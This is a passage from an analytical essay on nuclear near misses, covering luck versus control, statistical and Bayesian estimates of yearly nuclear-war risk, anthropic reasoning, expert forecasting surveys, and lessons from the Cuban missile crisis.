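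The case for good safeguards is the easiest to check, at least for people with access to them, but leaders have sometimes been wrong about what their own system would do. In 1962 the Kennedy administration announced a strategy of "flexible response", which promised alternatives to an all-out nuclear strike. Gavin found that James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary under President Nixon, was stunned when he examined the war plans and saw the rigid, massive plan that everyone believed Kennedy had got rid of. A president who had relied on the public strategy would have discovered the real options during a crisis.

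Fear, prudence and safeguards explain different events, though supporters of the argument often treat them as interchangeable. Fear of retaliation can explain why leaders avoided war over Berlin, but not why NORAD's false alarms ended, because an officer who believes that missiles are on the way may be more inclined to act. Comparing the display with the sensors ended those alarms. Survival therefore depended on several different things working, and it will depend on all of them continuing to work.

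### Whether the restraint will last

Followers of Waltz expect fear to last. *Just Like Yesterday* (Avey, 2023) describes their reasoning, which is that new nuclear states face the same constraints as the old ones and will behave much as they did. Gavin's best example is Mao Zedong's China, which had fought American forces in Korea, attacked India, gone through upheavals that killed millions of its own people and talked irresponsibly about winning a nuclear war. By Gavin's account, it then built few nuclear weapons, remained deterred and soon became a de facto American ally. Anyone who thinks a current government is too reckless to deter has to explain why Mao's government could be deterred.

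Safeguards may even have improved. *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay in the magazine Engelsberg Ideas, argues that the United States and Russia both have much better procedures for preventing catastrophe than they had in 1962. That is good evidence about those two countries, but not about how well newer nuclear states check warnings or guard warheads.

Prudence is the feature we can least expect to last. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of new nuclear powers run personalistic regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do little to restrain the leader's inclinations. She names four biases that could affect nuclear decisions in such regimes: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting one's own plans to go more smoothly than similar plans usually do), the illusion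 of validity (trusting a judgement because it feels coherent) and the prominence effect (letting the most salient goal crowd out the others).

McDermott calls these biases ubiquitous, which weakens her objection a little, because the leaders of the Cold War must then have had them too. Stalin and Mao were also as free of institutional restraint as any ruler today, but neither commanded a large force that could launch within minutes. Their record is evidence that an unrestrained ruler can have nuclear weapons without using them, but it is much weaker evidence about how such a ruler would respond to a doubtful warning with fifteen minutes to decide.

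Avey also reviews four recent books in which Mark Bell, Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber with Daryl Press deny that nuclear weapons changed world politics as much as Waltz's school believes. They all start by asking why nuclear-armed states, above all the United States, have gone on competing when the theory predicts that they should feel secure. This competition bears on whether the restraint will last. A government content with mutual vulnerability would leave it alone, but Gavin lists American efforts to escape it, including missile defence and plans to strike an opponent's nuclear forces first. If such efforts ever succeeded, they would weaken the fear that is supposed to keep the peace.

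A restraint can also persist and still be too weak. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, argues that deterrence will eventually fail through an accident or miscalculation, though perhaps not in the short or medium term, and that each generation that relies on it passes the danger to the next. His argument requires only a small, constant risk.

### Luck as a lack of control

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas counts an outcome as lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, or if it depended on a failure of control. The signalling officer who blocked the stairway on B-59 is an example of the first kind, if that account is true, since nobody had put him there to stop a nuclear torpedo. The second bomb at Goldsboro is an example of the second kind, since the failure of its parachute helped keep it from arming.

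This definition of luck concerns how harm was avoided, so it is narrower than the everyday word. When a well-designed switch withstands an unusual shock, the safe outcome may be surprising, but it is not lucky in this sense. If a barrier fails on a quiet night when nothing else goes wrong, the safe outcome is lucky, even though it may surprise no one.

Pelopidas worries that people who mistake luck for control become overconfident, which is itself dangerous. He traces this overconfidence to three failures to learn from nuclear crises, and he studies France, where some of the causes are especially acute. He thinks the problem became more pressing when the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis died. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) accuses scholars of a survivability bias. Everyone who writes nuclear history lives in a world where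 the crises ended well, so it is easy to believe that they were bound to.

Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland argue that treating every unknown as a manageable risk also creates false confidence. Their 2024 article *The False Promise of Nuclear Risk Reduction*, which Kalanyos (2025) reviews in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, criticises Schelling for dismissing too quickly what nobody can control or predict. Schelling had called colleagues who worried about how the Cuban crisis ended "a bunch of nervous nellies". Brinkmanship works as a policy only if leaders roughly know how much danger they are creating, because it requires them to raise or lower that danger on purpose.

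Kalanyos, a graduate student at Carleton University, goes further and defines nuclear luck as the gap in risk management, where a danger that someone should have prevented slips through but fails to escalate for reasons outside anyone's calculations. On this view nobody can put a number on luck, and Kalanyos criticises an earlier writer, Alan Phillips, for trying. But an outcome can be outside anyone's control and still have known odds, as a coin toss does. Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller, whom Kalanyos cites, separate ordinary risk from fundamental uncertainty, in which a decision-maker has no relevant information at all. The Goldsboro switch is closer to ordinary risk, because engineers could test other switches of the same type. What Soviet officers would have done with B-59's torpedo is closer to fundamental uncertainty.

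Several people who took part in nuclear policy have said luck played a role in such crises. Kalanyos's list includes General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command; Nikolai Leonov, who led the KGB's work on Cuba; and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who until late in life denied that luck played a role in the Cuban crisis. Such testimony seems persuasive because officials usually prefer to take credit. But Tierney (2024), in a study of fatalism among leaders, argues that leaders sometimes claim events were beyond their control to avoid responsibility for bad outcomes and protect their self-image. Someone who helped cause a crisis may find it easier to blame chance than to defend the choices that led to it. McNamara's change of mind therefore cannot settle how much control he had in 1962.

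### The officer who breaks the rules

By Pelopidas's definition, it is luck when an officer prevents a disaster by disobeying procedure, because the outcome depended on a failure of control. Chatham House similarly credits individuals who often disobeyed protocol with preventing disaster. A defender of the system can reply that armed forces put people rather than automatic switches in these posts because people can notice when a rule does not fit the situation. On that view, the officer's judgement was a safeguard that worked.

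During the West Coast radar alarm of October 1979, the duty officer held back the Nucflash conference that the rules required. The case shows why it is hard to say whether control failed in a near miss. Control failed, harmlessly, if it means following the written procedure, but it succeeded if it means telling real attacks from false alarms, since no second radar had confirmed the warning, which was a good reason to doubt it.

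A better test is to ask what other officers in the same post would have done. If nearly all of them would have held back, their restraint is part of how the system works, even if no manual mentions it, and we can expect it again. If only one in ten would have, the good outcome was mostly luck, even if the officer deserves credit for it. This test makes luck a matter of degree, and armed forces could estimate it for some posts by showing many crews the same false data. The estimate would be imperfect, because a crew that suspects an exercise will probably be calmer than one that expects to die.

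Disobedience is also a strange thing to rely on, since nuclear forces need obedience to prevent unauthorised launches. Officers who feel free to override rules might stop a mistaken launch or cause one. Anyone who counts disobedience as a safeguard has to show that it usually reduces the danger. The Chatham House cases cannot show this, because Lewis and Pelopidas collected events that came close to nuclear use but ended without it, and any disobedience in such events will mostly be the kind that helped.

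### What would have happened otherwise

To call an outcome lucky is to claim that it could easily have been different, and nobody can rerun the 1962 crisis to test that claim. Gavin notes that scholars have read millions of pages of documents and still disagree about what caused the First World War. He expects it to be even harder to explain why a war didn't happen. This is a fair objection to anyone who states as fact that luck saved the world.

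The objection applies just as much to claims of control. The claim that deterrence kept the peace implies that there would have been a great war without it, and nobody can test that either. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) begins with the Iliad, in which the Greeks would have given up the siege of Troy and sailed home if Hera had not sent Athena to stop them. Most explanations of why something happened also contain a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

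*Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas, 2023) argues that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than people generally assume. It adds that war plans and arms control proposals already depend on imagined futures. Strategists who make such plans are therefore in a poor position to reject all counterfactuals about the past. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) uses imagined futures to examine whether new technology will make nuclear war more likely.

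Some counterfactuals are still much better than others, mainly because they need fewer steps. Engineers can defend, part by part, the claim that a different switch position at Goldsboro would have caused an explosion, but getting from that explosion to a nuclear war takes several more assumptions, all about people. The claim that the superpowers would have fought a third world war without nuclear weapons requires imagining forty years of different politics. Claims of luck are therefore strongest when they concern a single barrier in a single event. Even if chance decided several such moments, it does not follow that chance prevented a nuclear war each time, because later barriers might have held.

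## What a record without nuclear war can prove statistically

An analyst can ask which levels of yearly risk are compatible with 81 years without nuclear use, from August 1945 to 2026, and leave aside whether luck or control explains that record. The record alone sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Near misses add information, but how much depends on assumptions the analyst has to supply.

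### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Suppose nuclear use has the same probability, p, every year. The probability of a year without nuclear use is then 1 − p. If the years are independent, the probability of 81 such years in a row is (1 − p)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Statisticians often set the upper limit on a risk at the level that would have given the actual record a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For 81 years without nuclear war, solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6 per cent a year.

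If the yearly risk were above 3.6 per cent, the world would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting this far without a nuclear war. This does not make it 95 per cent probable that the risk is below 3.6 per cent, because that probability also depends on a prior, which is the probability an analyst gave to each level of risk before looking at the record. The calculation also gives no lower limit, since a risk of zero fits the record perfectly.

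The record does little to distinguish between risks below the limit. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely would now favour the lower one by roughly two to one. Favouring it by twenty to one would take about 330 years without nuclear use. Yet the difference matters a great deal, because the chance of nuclear use over the next 81 years is 56 per cent at the higher risk and 8 per cent at the lower.

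The limit also depends on the starting date. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when the superpowers had thousands of warheads between them. Starting in 1955 shortens the record to 71 years and raises the limit to about 4.1 per cent.

### What the near misses add

The following example combines the rate of near misses and their closeness to war. It is only an illustration, with invented starting values.

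Before looking at the record, the analyst expects about one near miss every ten years, but she is very unsure. She describes the rate with a Gamma(1, 10 years) distribution, which makes low rates the most plausible and counts as much as observing one event in ten earlier years. She has no idea how likely a near miss is to become a war, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, with an average of one half. Her prior estimate of the risk of war is therefore 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent a year.

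After 81 years with n near misses, none of which became a war, Bayes' rule gives:

expected rate = (1 + n) / (10 + 81)

expected closeness = 1 / (2 + n)

The expected yearly risk is the near-miss rate multiplied by closeness. With 13 near misses, the rate is 14/91, or about 0.15 a year, and closeness is 1/15, so the risk is about 1.0 per cent. With no near misses, the rate falls to 1/91, but closeness stays at one half because nothing has tested the barriers. The risk is then about 0.55 per cent.

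An average closeness of one half may seem far too pessimistic. She could instead use a Beta(2,18) prior, which has an average of 10 per cent and gives only a 3 per cent chance that closeness is above a quarter. Her starting risk is then 1 per cent a year, and the formula for closeness becomes 2 / (20 + n).

| Near misses survived in 81 years | Yearly risk, uniform prior | Yearly risk, Beta(2,18) prior |
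|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 13 | 1.03% | 0.93% |
| 37 | 1.07% | 1.47% |
| 59 | 1.08% | 1.67% |

The last three counts are the number of entries in the lists by Lewis and Pelopidas, Tertrais, and Baum's group, excluding the Second World War. Those lists end before 2026 and follow different rules, so the table shows how the model's result changes with the count and does not measure the risk.

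With 13 near misses, survival lowers the estimate under both priors, but the estimate is still about twice as high as it would be for a record without near misses under the uniform prior, and more than eight times as high under the other. The two analysts' estimates began a factor of five apart and would have stayed that far apart after 81 years without a near miss, but after 13 near misses they nearly agree.

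A peaceful record can even make an analyst more worried. If she starts with the Beta(2,18) prior and there are 15 or more near misses, her final estimate is above her original 1 per cent, because the near misses raise her estimate of the rate more than survival lowers her estimate of closeness. But if the count is higher only because the definition of a near miss is looser, she should have started with a lower estimate of closeness.

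### The coin that teeters

In the Gamma and Beta example, each near miss counts simply as a success. Hellman wants to use more of the detail. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. By 2021 there had been 66 tails in a row. That would be evidence of a coin heavily weighted towards tails if it had dropped flat at once every time, but evidence of danger if it had sometimes teetered on its edge before landing tails. He thinks it clearly teetered in 1962.

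His method is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for disasters that have not happened yet. They break a disaster into a chain of steps and look for partial failures, in which the first steps happened but the later ones did not. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Before then, Concorde tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. The first two of the four steps had therefore already happened several times without a fatal accident, and engineers could have estimated the probability of the remaining two from fires on other aircraft.

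Nuclear history has its own partial failures. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones, and little except the pilots' discipline controlled their use. The U-2 left Soviet airspace before the fighters met. An engineer can conclude that arming the fighters this way was dangerous without knowing how likely a battle was.

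Estimating the probability of such steps is much harder than it was for the Concorde. Hellman suggests about 25 per cent for the use of B-59's nuclear torpedo, because one of the two Soviet officers reportedly wanted to use it. At Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it could lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman takes 50 per cent as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, since one of the two was willing to take the risk. But these pairs are famous because the officers disagreed. This method gives 50 per cent for any such dispute, however rarely officers favour the dangerous option.

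He reaches his overall estimate without these figures, by ruling out risks that are too high or too low. A risk of 10 per cent a year is too high, since the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of surviving 66 years. He thinks 0.1 per cent a year is too low, because it would mean current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a catastrophe became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, a thousand years would include about fifteen crises like the one over Cuba, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent a year as the nearest order of magnitude, by which he means anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. Over an 85-year life, this range gives a child born today between a 25 and a 92 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

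The upper bound is solid if the risk was roughly constant, but the lower one depends on how close the 1962 Cuban crisis came to nuclear war. One such crisis in 66 years gives a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent if each has about a 7 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the nuclear risk at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said those in the room had not thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. If every such war became nuclear, Kennedy's odds would give a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent from crises of this kind, while Bundy's estimate would give about 0.015 per cent.

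Hellman has good reason to doubt the lower estimates. The president's advisers did not know about the submarines' nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had deployed in Cuba to repel an invasion. McNamara later said that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons against an invasion. Still, this shows that an invasion would have been extremely dangerous, and Kennedy chose a blockade instead.

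A single crisis is also weak evidence of how often crises happen. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one event in 66 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 or so. Hellman's 1 per cent is a defensible guess, but the evidence does not rule out a risk several times smaller.

### Constant, independent and fully counted

All these calculations simplify, and their least realistic assumption is that the risk is the same every year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate anyway because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

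Variation in risk from year to year has only a small effect on the survival calculation. If the risk of nuclear war were 40 per cent in one year and 0.5 per cent in each of eighty others, it would average about 1 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding war for all 81 years would be 40 per cent, compared with 44 per cent at a steady 1 per cent. The record therefore limits how high the average risk could plausibly have been, but it can't show whether the risk was steady or whether this year is dangerous.

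Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that with any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of eventual nuclear use approaches 100 per cent. Matthew Rendall's argument that deterrence must eventually fail relies on this. But the chance need not approach 100 per cent if the risk keeps shrinking, and Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 model in which the yearly probability declines. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and each year's is 2 per cent smaller than the last, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is about 39 per cent.

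The risk of accidental nuclear war, at least, may have fallen as sensors and computers improved. But warning systems have also grown into much larger networks with more places where something can go wrong, and outsiders can't measure how reliable they are.

China also appears to be moving towards being able to launch on warning. Suppose two countries keep forces in that posture and a third joins them with the same rate of dangerous false alarms. The total rises by half, or by more if the new system is less reliable at first. But if better equipment meanwhile halved the rate in every country, the three together would have fewer such alarms than the original two had before. Which effect is larger depends on numbers that the governments keep secret.

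Better sensors do not prevent every mistake. In a conventional war, Chinese sensors might correctly detect stealthy American cruise missiles flying deep into China, but Chinese officers might mistake them for an attack on their missile silos.

For most of the past 81 years, the main danger was a war between two superpowers. There are now three large nuclear powers, so the Cold War years count for less in estimating the present risk. A government facing two rivals may build enough weapons to deter both at once, and each rival may see that force as a threat to itself. Many people expect this arrangement to be less stable, but there is no earlier case to test that expectation.

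The near-miss example also assumes that each event is a separate test of the barriers. Merging the three cases from October 1962 into one lowers the estimated yearly risk only from 1.03 to 1.01 per cent under the uniform prior. A shared cause of survival could matter much more. Suppose all 13 events ended well because of one cautious generation of officers, who have since retired. The analyst should still count 13 events when estimating the rate, but only one successful test when estimating closeness. Her estimate of the yearly risk would then be 5.1 per cent, slightly higher than before she looked at the record.

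Near misses that remain secret also ended without war, so leaving them off the list has a limited effect on the estimate. Doubling the count from 13 to 26 raises the estimate from 1.03 to 1.06 per cent under the uniform prior, and from 0.93 to 1.29 per cent under the other. However, the model would not reflect a hidden event's unusual closeness to war, because it includes only whether the world survived.

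### Whether survivors can trust their own record

One objection is that the survival record may prove nothing about the risk. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so survivors would find survival in their past whatever the risk had been. This would be an observation selection effect, which arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them.

Tegmark and Bostrom raised this objection about cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). One such disaster would be a collapse of empty space into a different state, spreading at the speed of light. They argued that the Earth's long history does not show such disasters to be rare. Even if such a disaster typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

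To get around this, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed much earlier. From this they concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. They state that the bound does not cover dangers that humans create, such as nuclear annihilation.

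The best-known version of the objection comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They use this term for the part of history that people cannot observe because it would have prevented their existence. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is:

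(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as survival becomes less likely, so they conclude that history gives us no basis for confidence about the chance of events certain to kill everyone. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards and thought deep history contains little information about man-made ones.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Suppose a geologist finds traces of ten eruptions in 110 periods, and each eruption had a 10 per cent chance of sparing humanity. The chance that humanity survived all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, whatever the underlying rate of eruptions. Survival therefore gives her no further reason to prefer one rate to another once she knows the number of eruptions. She should estimate the rate from the count, at about one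 eruption per eleven periods.

He thinks the objection fails because it considers only one of two effects that cancel out. Survivors do tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would produce. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.

He also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and, unlike a human, could have seen humanity die out. Otherwise the Martian and the human have the same evidence about eruptions, and it is hard to see why the human should reach a different estimate merely because he is human.

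Thomas expects resistance to one step, in which he treats ordinary chances in the usual way even when they affect how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers think the number of observers should change the calculation. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies one of their rules, the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers in their world. It compares a world with a 1 per cent chance of surviving the Cold War and one with a 90 per cent chance. If both were equally likely beforehand, survival lowers the probability of being in the dangerous world to 1.1 per cent. So even under this rule, survival is evidence of a lower risk.

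The argument from observer selection is even weaker for nuclear war, because a nuclear war need not kill everyone. People lived to record the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a war that killed a billion people would still leave billions to write about it. Even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, if humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war, the historical record would understate a true risk of 50 per cent by a factor of only 1.06. The survival record is therefore usable evidence, though limited mainly by its short length.

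### What experts and forecasters estimate

Since the record leaves such a wide range, some researchers ask people to estimate the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the largest systematic survey of nuclear experts. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Participants answered two surveys a month apart, one on routes to catastrophe and one on policies. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

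The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.26, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year. The table compares the expert and superforecaster estimates with some of the earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
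|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce humanity by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

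Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in the questions asked. A single nuclear attack is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity, so the high figure from 2005 and the low ones from 2022 could all be right. Experts and superforecasters really do disagree, because both groups answered the same question. Experts may see dangers that generalists miss, or people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it.

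Participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 per cent chance and thought it would roughly double the risk. An accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon would not change the median forecast. These forecasters evidently see conflicts between states as the main danger and weapon accidents like the one at Goldsboro as a largely separate problem.

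The survey is limited because most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. An article listed by Harvard's Belfer Center also reports an expert median of 5 per cent by 2045, but it appears to describe the same survey rather than provide independent confirmation.

A more basic problem is that nobody has a track record in predicting nuclear war. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to score. Scouras calls the existing estimates either intuitive or the product of very simple analysis. He adds that people are poor at judging their own uncertainty, for example when they set a range that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten.

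The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that measures how far skilled forecasters and experts differ, as a rough guide to how uncertain their forecasts are. In the 2024 survey, the two medians differ by a factor of five. It would take about 1,450 years without a nuclear catastrophe to favour the lower one by twenty to one, so peace alone will not soon show which is closer to the true risk.

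## What the handling of past crises shows

The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 thought that conflict between states affected the risk far more than weapon accidents did. Later leaders can learn from past crises that ended well because leaders handled them well, but if chance played a large part, some of the lessons that leaders drew may be dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis is the best case for telling good handling from chance, because tapes, memoirs and declassified papers show both what the leaders chose and what happened without their involvement.

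### What Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy saw U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for almost a week while a group of advisers, later called the ExComm, argued over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. On 22 October he announced a blockade, and Soviet ships turned back two days later. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to remove the missiles if the United States ended the blockade and promised not to invade. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first terms. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that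 he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Rusk, McNamara and four other senior Kennedy officials (1982) gave Kennedy and Khrushchev most of the credit for resolving the crisis. They praised the week of secret deliberation, because a quick decision could have carried a much higher risk of catastrophe. They also thought it wise that the blockade did not force Moscow to respond instantly, and that Kennedy demanded only the removal of the missiles. They considered American conventional strength around Cuba decisive, but not nuclear superiority, even though the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000 (Bernstein 2012, *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*).

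The six officials denied that the assurance about Turkey was a deal, because Kennedy had already wanted the obsolete missiles out. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) calls it a quid pro quo. Either way, Kennedy could deliver it on his own authority, and it made withdrawing easier for Khrushchev.

Kennedy also created some of the pressure he was under. In September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting such missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, in a remark that Bernstein quotes, he said he should have told the Soviets that he didn't care, because doing nothing after a warning would increase the risk. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, asks why Washington demanded a Soviet commitment within a day instead of continuing the blockade and negotiating. It points to the congressional elections in early November, but concedes that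 the ExComm probably never formally discussed them. Glaeser (2025), in *Social Science History*, also treats the link between elections and foreign policy as a lesson of the crisis. The deadline left less time to discover a mistake, whatever Kennedy's motive.

### What they did not know or control

The CIA believed there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba. There were about 162, including about 90 tactical ones for use against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned this only in January 1992, at a meeting in Havana. In remarks published in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001), he said that most of Kennedy's military and civilian advisers had recommended an attack only because they thought the warheads had not arrived. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said the same majority would have pressed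 for air strikes on Monday 29 October if Khrushchev had not given in the day before. He thought Kennedy would have refused. Avoiding nuclear war would then have depended on Kennedy overruling most of his advisers without knowing that the warheads were there, which was the strongest reason to overrule them.

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Khrushchev's permission. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the captain of the submarine B-59 may have called for his nuclear torpedo. The United States did not retaliate for the shootdown, so in that case leaders' restraint kept an event they had not controlled from escalating.

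Other units carried on with their plans. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) describes a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at 4 a.m. on 26 October. The missile flew towards a Pacific test range without Washington's knowledge, while crews were preparing the missiles around it to carry nuclear warheads. Toton and Scouras call the launch a high-risk event, but nobody knows whether Moscow noticed it. The Soviet Union had no satellites that could have seen it, so an observer near the base would have had to get a report to Moscow within minutes. The launch is good evidence that the president did not control everything his forces were doing, but weak evidence that this mistake nearly started a war.

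Toton and Scouras also describe a nuclear-armed B-52 that flew about 1,300 miles off course after its crew made a navigational error over Alaska. The bomber was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground station corrected it. This happened on 23 August, two months before the missile crisis, though some accounts place it during the crisis. On 22 October, Strategic Air Command raised the number of such flights from 12 to 66 a day. If crews made errors at the same rate per flight, the expected number of stray bombers rose more than fivefold. American leaders used alerts partly to show resolve, so some of the added risk of accidents came from steps they controlled.

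### Credit and luck

The Defense Department's assessment of its operations during the crisis praised an "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill", and the Air Force called its own response outstanding. McNamara signed the 1982 statement that credited the two leaders. He later said in Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War* that luck had prevented nuclear war.

McNamara had a better reason to change his mind than avoiding blame, since in 1982 he did not know about the tactical warheads. Even then, he and the other five had said the gravest risk was that leaders would lose control of events. In the interview he called Cuba the best-managed crisis since the Second World War and added that "we were also lucky". The two judgements are compatible, because management explains why the United States had not attacked by 28 October, while luck helps explain why no incident had forced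 it to and why a false belief about the warheads did no harm.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, also credited luck, but probably for a different reason. *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Sherwin, 2020) quotes his phrase "plain dumb luck". Acheson had argued for bombing the missile sites and later complained that Washington had been too eager to settle. He seems to have meant that a policy he thought too weak had happened to work. His own policy could have led to an invasion, in which American troops would have met Soviet forces with tactical nuclear weapons. His remark is therefore weak support for McNamara's version of the luck argument.

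Sherwin attributes the peace to luck as well as to several decisions, including Kennedy's refusal to follow the Joint Chiefs' advice to attack. He also credits the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, with frightening Khrushchev into believing that the Americans were about to start a war. That fear helped end the crisis, but it was hardly part of anyone's plan for a peaceful settlement.

Much of the story that the Cuban missile crisis was skilfully managed comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*. According to History News Network, recordings of the ExComm meetings show that his account of them was largely fictional. The best-known example of supposed skill is the "Trollope ploy", in which President Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second. History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On* rejects this version. The tapes show the president reading Khrushchev's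 demand that the US remove its missiles from Turkey aloud to his advisers on the morning of 27 October. That night he privately agreed to it, so the settlement owed more to compromise than to a trick.

### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the most studied nuclear crisis, but it may be a poor guide to others. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify crises by two conditions. The first is whether either side has, and recognizes, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A strong state may hope to destroy its opponent's arsenal, while a weak one may fear losing its own or plan to use it early to stop a conventional defeat. The second is whether leaders can control escalation. They have more control if their command systems are firm, both sides understand each other's red lines, they can communicate reliably,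 and nuclear forces stay away from the conventional fighting.

| Type | Incentive for first use | Control over escalation | Main nuclear danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Low overall | Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | A deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Escalation that no leader chose | Cuba, 1962 |
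| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Deliberate use and loss of control | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

At Doklam, Indian and Chinese troops faced each other over disputed land near Bhutan. Both countries had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, kept those weapons far from the border and stayed in contact. In such a crisis, each side may feel free to use conventional force because nuclear use seems unlikely. In the Kargil war, Pakistan's plans relied on using nuclear weapons first to offset India's stronger army, but India knew that crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between them, would be especially dangerous. Escalation could have happened one deliberate step at a time.

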